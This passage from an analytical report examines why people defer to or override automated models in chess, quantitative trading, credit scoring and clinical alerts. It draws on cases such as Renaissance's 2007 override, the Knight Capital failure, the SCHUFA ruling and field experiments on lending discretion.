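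Yet the leading players have not simply deferred to their engines. Edwards insists that the best of them decide each move themselves, and his own hours of analysis certainly amount to independent review. Rivalry may even encourage this effort, because when nearly all games end in draws, one extra win can decide a world championship. But few employers would pay for thousands of hours of review that ended in a draw. The players also enjoy analysing chess, so they probably keep checking long after a business would have stopped.

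A player who stops checking the engine's moves loses little in competition. If the second Lichess contributor is right, someone who always played the engine's first choice would draw almost every game and finish about half a point behind the champion. But a player who overrides the engine and blunders loses half a point straight away. Rivalry alone imposes this penalty, with no manager, regulator or court involved.

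It also limits how far people can follow their preferences. Edwards loves an opening called the Kan Sicilian and is still free to play it, but he warns that doing so in a correspondence game now risks a loss. This is the strongest support that chess gives to the argument from competition, since the risk of following a personal taste comes entirely from opponents who would exploit it.

In chess, however, it is unusually hard for a person to do better by refusing the machine's advice. The engine has complete information about the position, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Edwards knew Haugen's habits, which were among the few useful facts that weren't on the board. A bank's credit model has much less of the relevant information, so a loan officer who never refuses its advice may lose more than a chess player who never refuses the engine's.

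## Quantitative trading, where the veto moves from trades to limits

Trading resembles chess in that every decision ends in a measurable gain or loss, and resembles lending in that the model has only part of the relevant information. Investors therefore have a strong reason to use good models, but people should also have more chances to improve on them than chess players do. How they can refuse a model's decisions depends on the type of firm:

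| Type of firm | What people can refuse | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-frequency trader | A strategy, or all further orders | Before trading starts, or by stopping the system |
| Systematic fund | Any position, though the firm may discourage it | Mostly in emergencies |
| Discretionary fund | Any suggestion from a model | Before each trade |

High-frequency traders buy and sell within milliseconds, so nobody can approve their trades one by one. The software trades autonomously, and people control it by choosing its strategy, limiting how much it can buy or lose, and switching it off. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) describes systematic funds as following rules that a computer carries out with little or no daily intervention, though many of these funds trade slowly enough for someone to step in. In discretionary funds, people make the daily investment decisions,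 often with help from models. The model is usually an advisory AI only in discretionary funds.

### Why systematic funds restrict overrides

The best-known systematic firm is Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982. Its Medallion Fund made about $55 billion in profit over 28 years, according to Fin24 (2016). Unlike high-frequency traders, Renaissance holds positions for anything from moments to months, Simons's biographer Gregory Zuckerman told a podcast by Intercontinental Exchange.

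In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), Brown lists "no interference" among the firm's principles. He explains that the staff know how to build large mathematical models but have no special insight into economics or markets. On rare occasions, he says, they reduce their positions because they think the model underestimates the risk from some event in the world. Unlike the loan officer who knew about the bakery's contract, Renaissance's scientists seldom have information that the model lacks.

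Even a trader who did have it would struggle to prove that their overrides helped, because each of the model's predictions is only slightly better than a guess. Brown once gave the example of sunshine in Paris, which correctly predicted a rise in the French market only slightly more than half the time. Suppose that each trade wins or loses $1 and that a model is right 51% of the time. A thousand trades will earn $20 on average. Someone who blocks 100 of them at random reduces this to $18, and someone who reverses 100 at random reduces it to $16. A trader with real insight could beat $20, but luck typically moves the result of 100 trades by about $10 in either direction, so it would take thousands of overrides to tell insight from luck. A fund can test a new rule on decades of past prices, but it can't test overrides this way because it can't know what a frightened manager would have done.

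Overrides also make the fund's real trades differ from the ones it tested. When Brown joined Renaissance in 1993, its system for trading shares made money in simulations but lost it in the market. He and his colleague Robert Mercer rewrote the code. Zuckerman says a programmer later helped discover that the model was using an old, fixed figure for the S&P 500 share index, which spoiled its hedging. Correcting that figure improved every trade that depended on it, whereas a veto changes only one trade. The firm's independent review therefore happens mostly when people build and test the model.

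None of these reasons depends on having rivals, and Brown says he pays no attention to what other firms do. But in 2013 he also described finance as ruthless, because a firm whose models are worse than its competitors' goes broke. That kind of competition hurts firms that make bad overrides as well as firms with bad models.

Leaving the model alone has sometimes been a mistake. In March 2000, just before internet shares collapsed, Renaissance's head of risk control told Brown he was worried about the size of the firm's Nasdaq holdings. Brown replied that the computer knew what it was doing. After three days of heavy losses, Brown told Simons that he had failed to appreciate the risk and offered to resign. Simons refused, saying the experience had made Brown more valuable. Fear of blame is therefore unlikely to explain why Brown has continued to defend leaving the model alone.

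### The losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative funds suffered record losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tried to reconstruct the events with a simple strategy that buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The amount it invests in share i is

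w = −(1/N) × (R_i − R_m)

where N is the number of shares, R_i is the share's return on the previous day and R_m is the average return. If a share rose 3% when the average rose 1%, the strategy bets that it will fall, and it bets twice as much as on a share that rose 2%.

This strategy lost money for three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. Real funds of this type borrow heavily, which magnifies their returns. The last two columns below show my calculation of the running total for funds whose returns are four times as large, as a share of the capital they started with:

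| Day | Strategy's return | Fund that keeps its positions | Fund that halves them after Wednesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.6% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −16.0% | −16.0% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −27.4% | −21.7% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | −3.7% | −9.8% |

Overriding the model on Wednesday evening would have cost about 6 percentage points by the end of the week. But if the fund's lenders would have demanded their money back after a 25% fall, keeping its positions would have forced the fund to sell on Thursday, miss the recovery and finish at least 27% down. The same override could therefore have been a costly mistake or saved the fund, depending on how patient its lenders were. A model that only predicts share prices cannot take that into account.

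Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when at least one large fund quickly sold its holdings, perhaps to repay lenders after losing money on mortgages. Its sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions. Those funds then sold too, which added to the losses and made them miss part of Friday's recovery. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and concluded that the selling had started in July. They also found signs that market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, began withdrawing capital on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers.

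The quick recovery fits this account, since prices probably would not have bounced back on Friday if the strategy had stopped working for good. But the account rests on simulations and market prices, because the funds kept their trades secret. Khandani and Lo call it speculative and tentative.

#### What Renaissance did

Medallion lost almost $1 billion in a few days, around a fifth of the fund, according to Fin24. Simons was scared and wanted to cut the firm's positions sharply. The head of risk control agreed, and Mercer did not object. Brown, who had hurried back from holiday, saw that the model was predicting larger gains than he had ever seen. He concluded that other funds were dumping similar holdings at ridiculous prices, and argued that Renaissance should keep its positions or even increase them. He lost the argument three to one but persuaded the others to sell more slowly, and prices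 later recovered.

Renaissance almost certainly did override its model, though some accounts differ. Fin24 reported that the executives were only on the verge of selling when the market turned, and that they learned not to mess with the models. In a New Yorker profile quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The New Yorker Profiles Jim Simons*, Simons says he succeeded because he "never overrode the model". But Brown took part in the decision and had no obvious reason to invent his own defeat, and Zuckerman's book supports his account. According to Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), the book describes Simons deciding to sell, and staff complaining afterwards that the firm would have gained more if he had left the system alone. Simons replied that he would make the same decision again.

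The sales probably cost the firm money, although Medallion still finished the year up 85.9%. They were not necessarily a bad decision, because Simons did not know when the selling would stop, and the firm might not have survived another week of it. Brown concluded that Renaissance should always hold enough in reserve to wait out such a period. The firm could then decide how much risk to bear while everyone was calm, and avoid having to veto the model's trades in a panic.

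#### Rivalry and borrowing

Competition may have made such reserves harder to keep. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.44% a day in 2000 but only 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs. Khandani and Lo attribute the long decline partly to growing competition. To earn as much in 2007 as in 2000, a fund would have needed positions more than three times as large relative to its capital, and it would have had to borrow most of the extra money.

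Khandani and Lo describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. All funds would be safer if they agreed to borrow less, but any fund that broke the agreement would earn more while the others held back. They expected competition to push managers and their lenders into an "arms race" instead. This resembles the trap in the game between two banks, except that the rivals give up a margin of safety rather than the review of each decision. It also differs from that game's crowding version, in which a firm can profit by doing what its rivals don't. A fund with plenty of cash could have bought cheaply on 9 August, but it would have looked worse than its competitors in the years before.

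This is the most convincing way rivalry could weaken human control over trading models. Staff at a fund that borrows heavily can have every right to override the model but no good way to use that right, because by the time they want to sell, everyone else does too.

### Do funds that follow models do better?

Seth Klarman, head of the investment firm Baupost, once told an audience at Harvard Business School that his work took creativity and finesse that a computer would never have. Brown spoke after him and, by his own account, replied that Garry Kasparov had said much the same about chess after beating IBM's computer Deep Blue, and then lost the rematch.

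In investing, the evidence up to 2014 was much less one-sided. Harvey and colleagues compared systematic and discretionary hedge funds between 1996 and 2014, starting from a database of more than 9,000 funds and excluding the smallest. They looked at equity funds, which trade shares, and macro funds, which bet on broad movements in markets such as bonds and currencies. They also estimated how much of each group's return an investor could have got from well-known strategies, such as simply holding shares. The average annual results, after fees and above the return on cash, were:

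| Group | Return | Return after adjustment | Volatility of adjusted return | Adjusted return ÷ volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic macro | 5.0% | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.9% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds beat discretionary ones by 3.3 percentage points a year after adjustment, but were about twice as volatile. The difference has a t-statistic of 1.66, below the 2 that researchers usually want before they rule out luck. If the gap and the volatility stayed the same, reaching 2 would take about 27 years of data. Systematic and discretionary equity funds had almost identical adjusted returns.

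The choice of manager mattered far more than the choice of style. Within each of the four groups, a fund at the 75th percentile had an adjusted return 5.9 to 10.5 points higher than one at the 25th percentile. An investor who left a good stock-picker for an average systematic fund would probably have done worse.

Harvey was an adviser to Man Group, which runs large systematic funds, and his three co-authors were current or former employees. They might be expected to favour systematic funds, so their finding that the two styles performed about equally is more credible than a finding that systematic funds did clearly better would have been.

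More importantly, the comparison doesn't measure how much managers defer to models. Harvey and colleagues classed a fund as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model", and as discretionary otherwise. A discretionary manager might still accept nearly everything a model suggests, and a systematic firm might override its model in a crisis, as Renaissance did. The study period also ended before funds could use today's language models. The results show that a fund could keep people in charge of daily decisions and stay competitive in those two decades, but this may have become harder since.

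### Whether investors leave managers who refuse models

Hedge fund investors are demanding and can quickly withdraw their money from a manager who falls behind. In 2016, according to Fin24, investors put $21 billion into quantitative hedge funds and withdrew $60 billion from all the others. Assets at Two Sigma, a quantitative firm, had grown from $5 billion during the financial crisis to $37 billion. Well-known traditional traders such as Paul Tudor Jones and Steve Cohen were hiring more computer scientists in the hope of better returns.

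These figures fit the argument from competition, but they are weak evidence for it. They cover one year, and investors were leaving managers whose results had disappointed them, whether or not those managers had refused good advice from a model. The traders who hired computer scientists were adopting models, but they may still have overruled them.

Some investors push in the opposite direction. Harvey and colleagues reported in 2017 that some of the world's largest hedge fund investors avoided systematic funds partly or entirely. Some found these funds hard to understand, or expected their reliance on past data to make them perform badly. A manager could therefore attract some customers by keeping people in charge. At the end of 2014, systematic funds made up 31% of hedge funds and managed 26% of the industry's money.

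Following a model has not protected firms from failure either. Khandani and Lo write that the events of August 2007 caused several quantitative managers to collapse. By then Renaissance had closed its Medallion fund to nearly everyone but its own employees, so the fund was unusually safe from impatient customers. Its managers still overrode the model, so they must have feared something other than losing clients, and Brown and Zuckerman both suggest they feared ruin.

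### Knight Capital and the limit that stopped nothing

High-frequency systems can do great damage before anyone works out what is wrong. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how this happened at a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Knight's software was ordinary code with a bug, not AI, but it could send orders without anyone's approval, so the case is a good test of whether people can stop an autonomous system in time.

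In late July 2012, Knight installed a new program on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician forgot the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new program reused a software switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded so that it could stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

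On the morning of 1 August, orders reached the forgotten server and triggered the old function, which kept trading because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

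People had several chances to intervene:

- From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit for that account or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
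- While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new program from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Nobody had deferred to the software, and Knight's managers had full formal authority to disconnect it. But the firm had no procedure that told technicians when to do so, and the orders continued for 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. During that time the managers had almost no real authority over the system.

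The account that accumulated the positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew steadily, they would have passed the limit in about a second. A person could not have reacted that quickly, but an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once.

Competition seems to explain little of this. Knight did have a deadline, because a new New York Stock Exchange programme started on 1 August. But the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident, and that check would have cost very little. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Its fixes covered only that system, and it did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

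### Kill switches and limits on orders

A *kill switch* cancels a system's outstanding orders or cuts it off from the market. A *pre-trade limit* blocks an order before it reaches the market if, for example, the order is too large or would push the firm's risk above a set level. Both let people refuse in advance orders they would have no time to refuse one by one. The limit is usually the stronger protection because it acts as fast as the software and nobody has to notice a problem first.

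The US already required such limits when Knight's system failed. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Brokers must review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and judged them sufficient, without considering what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

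The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more explicit about stopping trading. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, a capability termed "kill functionality", and must limit the price, value and volume of its orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must also switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, a requirement that would have suited Knight's case well.

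These rules bind competitors too, so a firm does not lose business just by having a limit. But each firm largely sets its own limit, and a tight one can block profitable trades. The pressure that leads funds to borrow more could therefore also lead them to set high limits, and outsiders would have trouble noticing until something went wrong.

Stopping a system also has drawbacks. It prevents new trades but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought, which is why Knight lost hundreds of millions of dollars on its unwanted positions. Stopping can also be sensible for one firm but harm the rest of the market if many firms do it together. During the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, Renaissance saw absurd prices and delayed data and sensibly used its veto to stop trading for a while. In August 2007, according to Khandani and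 Lo, the market makers who withdrew their capital made the losses worse for everyone still trading.

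## Credit scoring, where lenders, investors and courts treat a score as the decision

A credit cut-off works much like a trading limit. The lender chooses it in advance, and software can apply it to thousands of applicants before anyone reads their applications. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), part of a US bank regulator's manual on credit cards, describes systems that automatically approve applicants in one range of scores and decline those in another. Some lenders set a band of scores around the cut-off and have a person review the applicants in it.

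Within the automatic ranges, the software acts autonomously, with nobody approving each decision. It only advises on the files that reach a person, so the loan officer may have no say over most applicants. Much of what looks like deference in consumer lending is therefore a choice that managers made once, when they let the software act. Managers still control the cut-off, which they set by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra defaults.

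Lenders distinguish two kinds of override. In a *low-side override*, staff approve an applicant who fails the cut-off, and in a *high-side override*, they decline one who passes. The FDIC also sorts overrides by reason: new information, a special policy or intuition. Approving the bakery because of its supermarket contract would be a low-side override based on new information.

OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the regulator of US national banks, measured the two kinds separately:

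high-side rate = applicants declined above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above it

low-side rate = applicants approved below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below it

The results depend heavily on how a bank treats the band. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank whose staff review everyone scoring from 190 to 210. Staff decline 30 of the 600 applicants above the band, and approve 50 of the 100 in it and 6 of the 300 below it. The high-side rate is 5%. If the bank leaves out the band, its low-side rate is 6/300, or 2%. The OCC objected to leaving it out and wanted banks to use the top of the band as the cut-off, which would make the low-side rate 56/400, or 14%.

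The OCC also told banks to set maximum override rates, record the reason for every override and track how the loans performed. If a bank could not show that a type of override worked, it was supposed to phase it out. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, from the same 2007 manual, warned that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". Frequent overrides make the system hard to evaluate, since the bank's losses no longer come only from people whom the score approved.

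Overrides can also expose a bank to claims of discrimination. If staff approve a white applicant who failed the cut-off, examiners may look for a similar minority applicant whom the bank declined. BankersOnline, a trade website, reported a rumour that examiners became suspicious once overrides exceeded 10%, though it warned that no such rule appeared in the examiners' written procedures. Such a rumour could lead a cautious bank to discourage even profitable overrides. But regulators did not want banks to eliminate exceptions. The FDIC told examiners to look closely at a lender that reported none, because its policy might be too vague to restrict anything.

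### How one lender's score hurts another

Rivals create a different kind of pressure. Suppose 1,000 people each want a loan, and 900 would repay while 100 would default. A repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $6,000. Lenders A and B can't tell the two groups apart, so each approves half of the applicants.

Lender A then buys a score that flags 60% of the people who would default and 10% of those who would repay. It declines everyone flagged, and they all go to lender B:

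| | Repaid loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each lender before the score | 450 | 50 | 10% | $150,000 |
| Lender A with the score | 405 | 20 | 4.7% | $285,000 |
| Lender B without it | 495 | 80 | 13.9% | $15,000 |

Lender B's profit falls by 90%, although it has not changed its policy. A lender that ranks risk badly attracts the borrowers its rivals reject, which economists call *adverse selection*. If lender A also cut its interest rate and won over 16 of lender B's good borrowers, lender B would lose money.

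Lender B can recover by buying the same score. Both lenders then decline the same 150 people, 90 of whom would have repaid. Approving those people at random would lose an average of $1,800 per loan. But an officer who could pick out 40 of the good borrowers, and let in only two bad ones, would add $28,000 to the lender's profit. In this example, a lender facing competition loses by ignoring the score in general but gains from overrides based on good information. Those overrides may become more valuable as more lenders use scores because, as the FDIC points out, a credit bureau's score is available to every lender and so gives none of them an advantage.

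The example probably exaggerates the pressure, since it assumes that everyone lender A rejects applies to lender B. If only a third did, lender B would still earn $105,000. Many borrowers do not shop around much. *Credit Constraints and Search Frictions* examined about 5.6 million car loans from 326 US institutions and found that interest rates and loan terms jumped at particular credit scores, which varied by institution. Some borrowers accepted higher rates than lenders were offering to otherwise similar people. A lender with an unusual cut-off can evidently keep many customers who could get better terms elsewhere.

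### What scoring did for a car lender

In *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) measured the value of credit scoring at a US company that financed used cars for people with low incomes or poor credit records. Before June 2001, staff at its dealerships interviewed applicants without checking their credit histories, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 up front. The company then began using credit-bureau data and its own scoring algorithm. It required up to $1,500 up front from the riskiest applicants and let safer ones borrow more to buy better cars.

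A 2009 draft of the study compared the calendar year 2000 with the year after the change:

| | High-risk applicants | Low-risk applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who bought a car | Fell by more than half, from almost 25% | Little change |
| Default rate among buyers | Fell from 70% to 62% | Little change |
| Profit per loan | Rose by $1,205 | Rose by $1,059 |
| Profit per applicant | Fell slightly | Rose by $595 |

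The gain of more than $1,000 per loan was very large, since the average loan was only about $9,000. Among high-risk applicants, the gain came mostly from better repayment, because the higher down payment screened out many of the people most likely to default. Among low-risk applicants, it came mostly from larger loans at interest rates close to 30%. The company spent roughly $1,000 on selling and managing each loan, and after allowing for this, the fall in profit per high-risk applicant becomes a gain of $105.

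This was a comparison over time at one company, so something else may have changed too. But the applicants were similar in both periods, and adjusting for local unemployment and house prices made the gains per loan larger. A lender without a score would have struggled to compete with this company for the same borrowers.

However, the gains came from having a score and building a lending policy around it. The study did not test what would happen if staff could overrule the score in individual cases. There is some evidence that the score replaced uneven local judgement. The 2013 version found that profits became more similar across dealerships, although the draft had found little sign of this.

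### Experiments with lenders' discretion

*Rise of the Machines* compared human and algorithmic underwriting in a randomised experiment on car loans. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. Human underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, where their judgement might have been expected to help most. The gap was also wider near thresholds where the underwriters' own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. This is good evidence against leaving the whole decision to people, but people who start from the software's recommendation and occasionally override it could do better than either people or software alone.

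Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, came closer to testing a veto. They studied companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit and subscribe to Credit2B, a service that scores those customers with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each. According to their 2019 draft, the experiment covered 428 of these companies. From 30 November 2018, about half of them, chosen at random, could raise or lower the recommended limit with an on-screen slider. They were told to use it to reflect their expertise and private information.

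The companies in both groups could already lend more or less than Credit2B recommended, but many limited their staff's freedom to do so. Some staff had to follow the recommendation, and others needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Credit2B's report was often part of the paperwork for approving a loan. Moving the slider changed the report, so staff could follow their own judgement and still have a report that matched their decision. The experiment therefore made it easier to refuse the recommendation without giving anyone new information or changing the competition they faced.

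Departures from the recommended limits increased 18% more among companies with the slider than in the control group. The slider did not increase their total lending. They cut many limits slightly, raised fewer limits by larger amounts, and moved some of their lending towards customers with lower scores. Even so, the credit risk of their portfolios fell more than in the control group, and their future sales orders rose more.

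In the 2019 draft, the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least information. For listed companies and private firms with social media accounts, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. This fits the example of the two lenders, since overriding the score helped where people were most likely to know something it did not reflect.

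Competition seems to have made staff override the model more. The draft found especially large departures from the model's recommendations for customers whom several suppliers were competing to serve. In this group, companies with the slider ended up with riskier customers than the control companies did, but they also won more future orders. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time, while the seller also wanted the customer's business, so competition gave staff a reason to override a cautious recommendation.

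The data end in February 2019, after only three months with the slider, so some bad loans may not appear in them. These lenders also profit from selling goods. A bank earns mainly interest and fees, so it has less reason to accept a risky borrower. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board, although the company would arguably have gained more from a finding that its model needed no correction.

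According to a presentation of *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), staff at a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang decided on small-business loans without AI from 2016 to 2020, AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since made the decisions with recommendations from AI. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more *soft information*, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

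This is only one company, but it is a counterexample to the forecast that firms will steadily remove people from decisions. The loans were typically several hundred thousand yuan, or tens of thousands of dollars, so an officer's time cost little compared with the amount at risk.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, discusses a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. A lender that discourages overrides to stay competitive could therefore make its own decisions worse.

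### Mortgage buyers and their software

US lenders sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that guarantee investors against default. Both provide software that assesses a loan application and returns a recommendation (Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor). Formally, the lender still decides whether to make the loan.

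Lenders have a financial reason to follow the software. If it approves an application and the lender entered accurate data, the buyer gives up some of its rights to hold the lender responsible for a bad underwriting decision. A lender can assess the applicant by hand instead, but it must meet separate and often stricter requirements and runs a greater risk of having to buy the loan back. A loan officer who knows something good about an applicant therefore has to persuade the buyer as well as the bank. If neither company will take the loan, the lender has to find another buyer or tie up its own money for as long as 30 years.

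A lender can much more easily decline an applicant the software approves, because the buyer doesn't penalise it for a loan it never made, and it loses only the profit on that loan. Suppose the lender would earn $3,000 from making and selling a mortgage, but would lose $60,000 if it later had to buy the mortgage back. It should decline the applicant if it thinks the chance of a buyback is above 5%, whatever the software recommends.

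Lenders often reject applicants despite such approvals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied confidential data on mortgage applications that include the software's recommendations. In a 2021 draft, they noted that lenders often impose tougher standards than the software does. Many of these refusals probably follow the lender's own written rules, so they may be high-side overrides by the company, with little judgement by the loan officer.

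Bhutta and colleagues studied whether lenders' decisions were racially biased. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their resources, and the software, which ignores race, approved them less often. Differences in measured risk explained most of the gap in lenders' refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. They used the software's recommendations to interpret the rest, because software that ignores race can treat groups with the same measured risk differently only if it responds to risk factors missing from the researchers' data. They found evidence of such factors and concluded that these explain at least part of the remaining gap.

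NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises a study in which lenders that dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers estimated that discrimination led to between 0.74 million and 1.3 million rejections from 2009 to 2015. They argued that these rejections must have been unprofitable, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac covered the risk of default.

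If the researchers are right, many lenders turned away profitable customers for years and stayed in business, which would be further evidence that competition corrects bad overrides slowly. They did find that discrimination declined over the period, and suggested that competition from automated lenders or easier shopping around might have been responsible. But Bhutta and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt the size of the estimate, since some applicants who looked comparable may have been riskier in ways the data did not show.

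### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

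Her case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

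The Court was worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, national or EU law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. It must also meet the GDPR's safeguards, which for decisions that rely on a contract or consent include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result.

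In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court asked who had real authority, even though the bank had formal authority. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court's conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score could therefore be an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank, but only advice when sent to another whose staff often approve people with poor scores.

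The finding that banks almost always refuse people with poor scores does not show whether they defer to SCHUFA or review each file and usually agree. The same is true of any low override rate. The finding also covers only low-side overrides, in which a bank lends despite a poor score. A bank could refuse nearly everyone with a poor score and still turn down many applicants with good ones.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula does not meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell the applicant how different personal data would have changed the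 outcome. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

An explanation might also help the loan officer. If she knows that the bakery scored badly because of low expected sales, she can see that the supermarket contract matters. With only the number, she can't tell whether the score already reflects such facts. But the GDPR protects individuals, so the bakery's owner could rely on these rulings only if the score concerned her personally.

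### Current rules in the United States and the EU

US regulators relaxed their approach in April 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued new guidance on the risks of relying on models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it replaces the agencies' main guidance from 2011 and withdraws the OCC's 1997 bulletin, including its advice on override limits. The new guidance covers how banks build, test, monitor and govern their models, but it is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

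The guidance still covers conventional credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The agencies said they would ask for public comments on how banks use AI. In the meantime, banks can keep their own limits on overrides, and laws against discrimination in lending still apply.

The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assign competent staff to that oversight and assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

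### Rivals, funders and supervisors

Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these pressures contributes to deference. Competition is probably the main reason lenders need a good score at all, since the car lender's gains were too large for a direct competitor to ignore. It explains much less about why a loan officer follows the score on a particular application. When lenders intend to sell a mortgage, their reluctance to approve someone the software does not approve probably comes mostly from the buyers of the loans. For loans that a bank keeps, its own limits on overrides are likely to matter more, and US supervisors encouraged those limits for decades.

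Competition among lenders can make a funder's pressure harder to resist. A bank with no competitors could approve a borrower whom Fannie Mae would reject, keep the loan and charge enough interest to cover the extra cost. If other lenders are competing for the same borrower, the bank may not be able to charge that much. But if Fannie Mae would reject the borrower whoever made the loan, the other lenders face the same problem, and a bank with good private information might still win the business.

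The withdrawal of the OCC's bulletin provides a possible test of whether supervisors were holding overrides down. If they were, low-side override rates should rise at national banks that relax their limits, particularly on loans they keep. If rates rise on those loans but not on mortgages they sell, that would suggest the buyers are still discouraging overrides. To detect the effect of competition, researchers would also need to compare similar loans in towns with many lenders and towns with few.

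## Clinical decision support, where doctors refuse often and liability cuts both ways

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a hospital computer, software may interrupt with a warning, for example that the drug reacts badly with another the patient takes. The doctor can change the prescription or dismiss the warning, and usually dismisses it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of research, gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts in different health systems. By comparison, bail judges overrode 18% of their algorithm's recommendations.

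More recent override rates also vary a lot. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, with rates from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, though many were only putting off a decision. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the pressure again, check the chart or talk to the patient.

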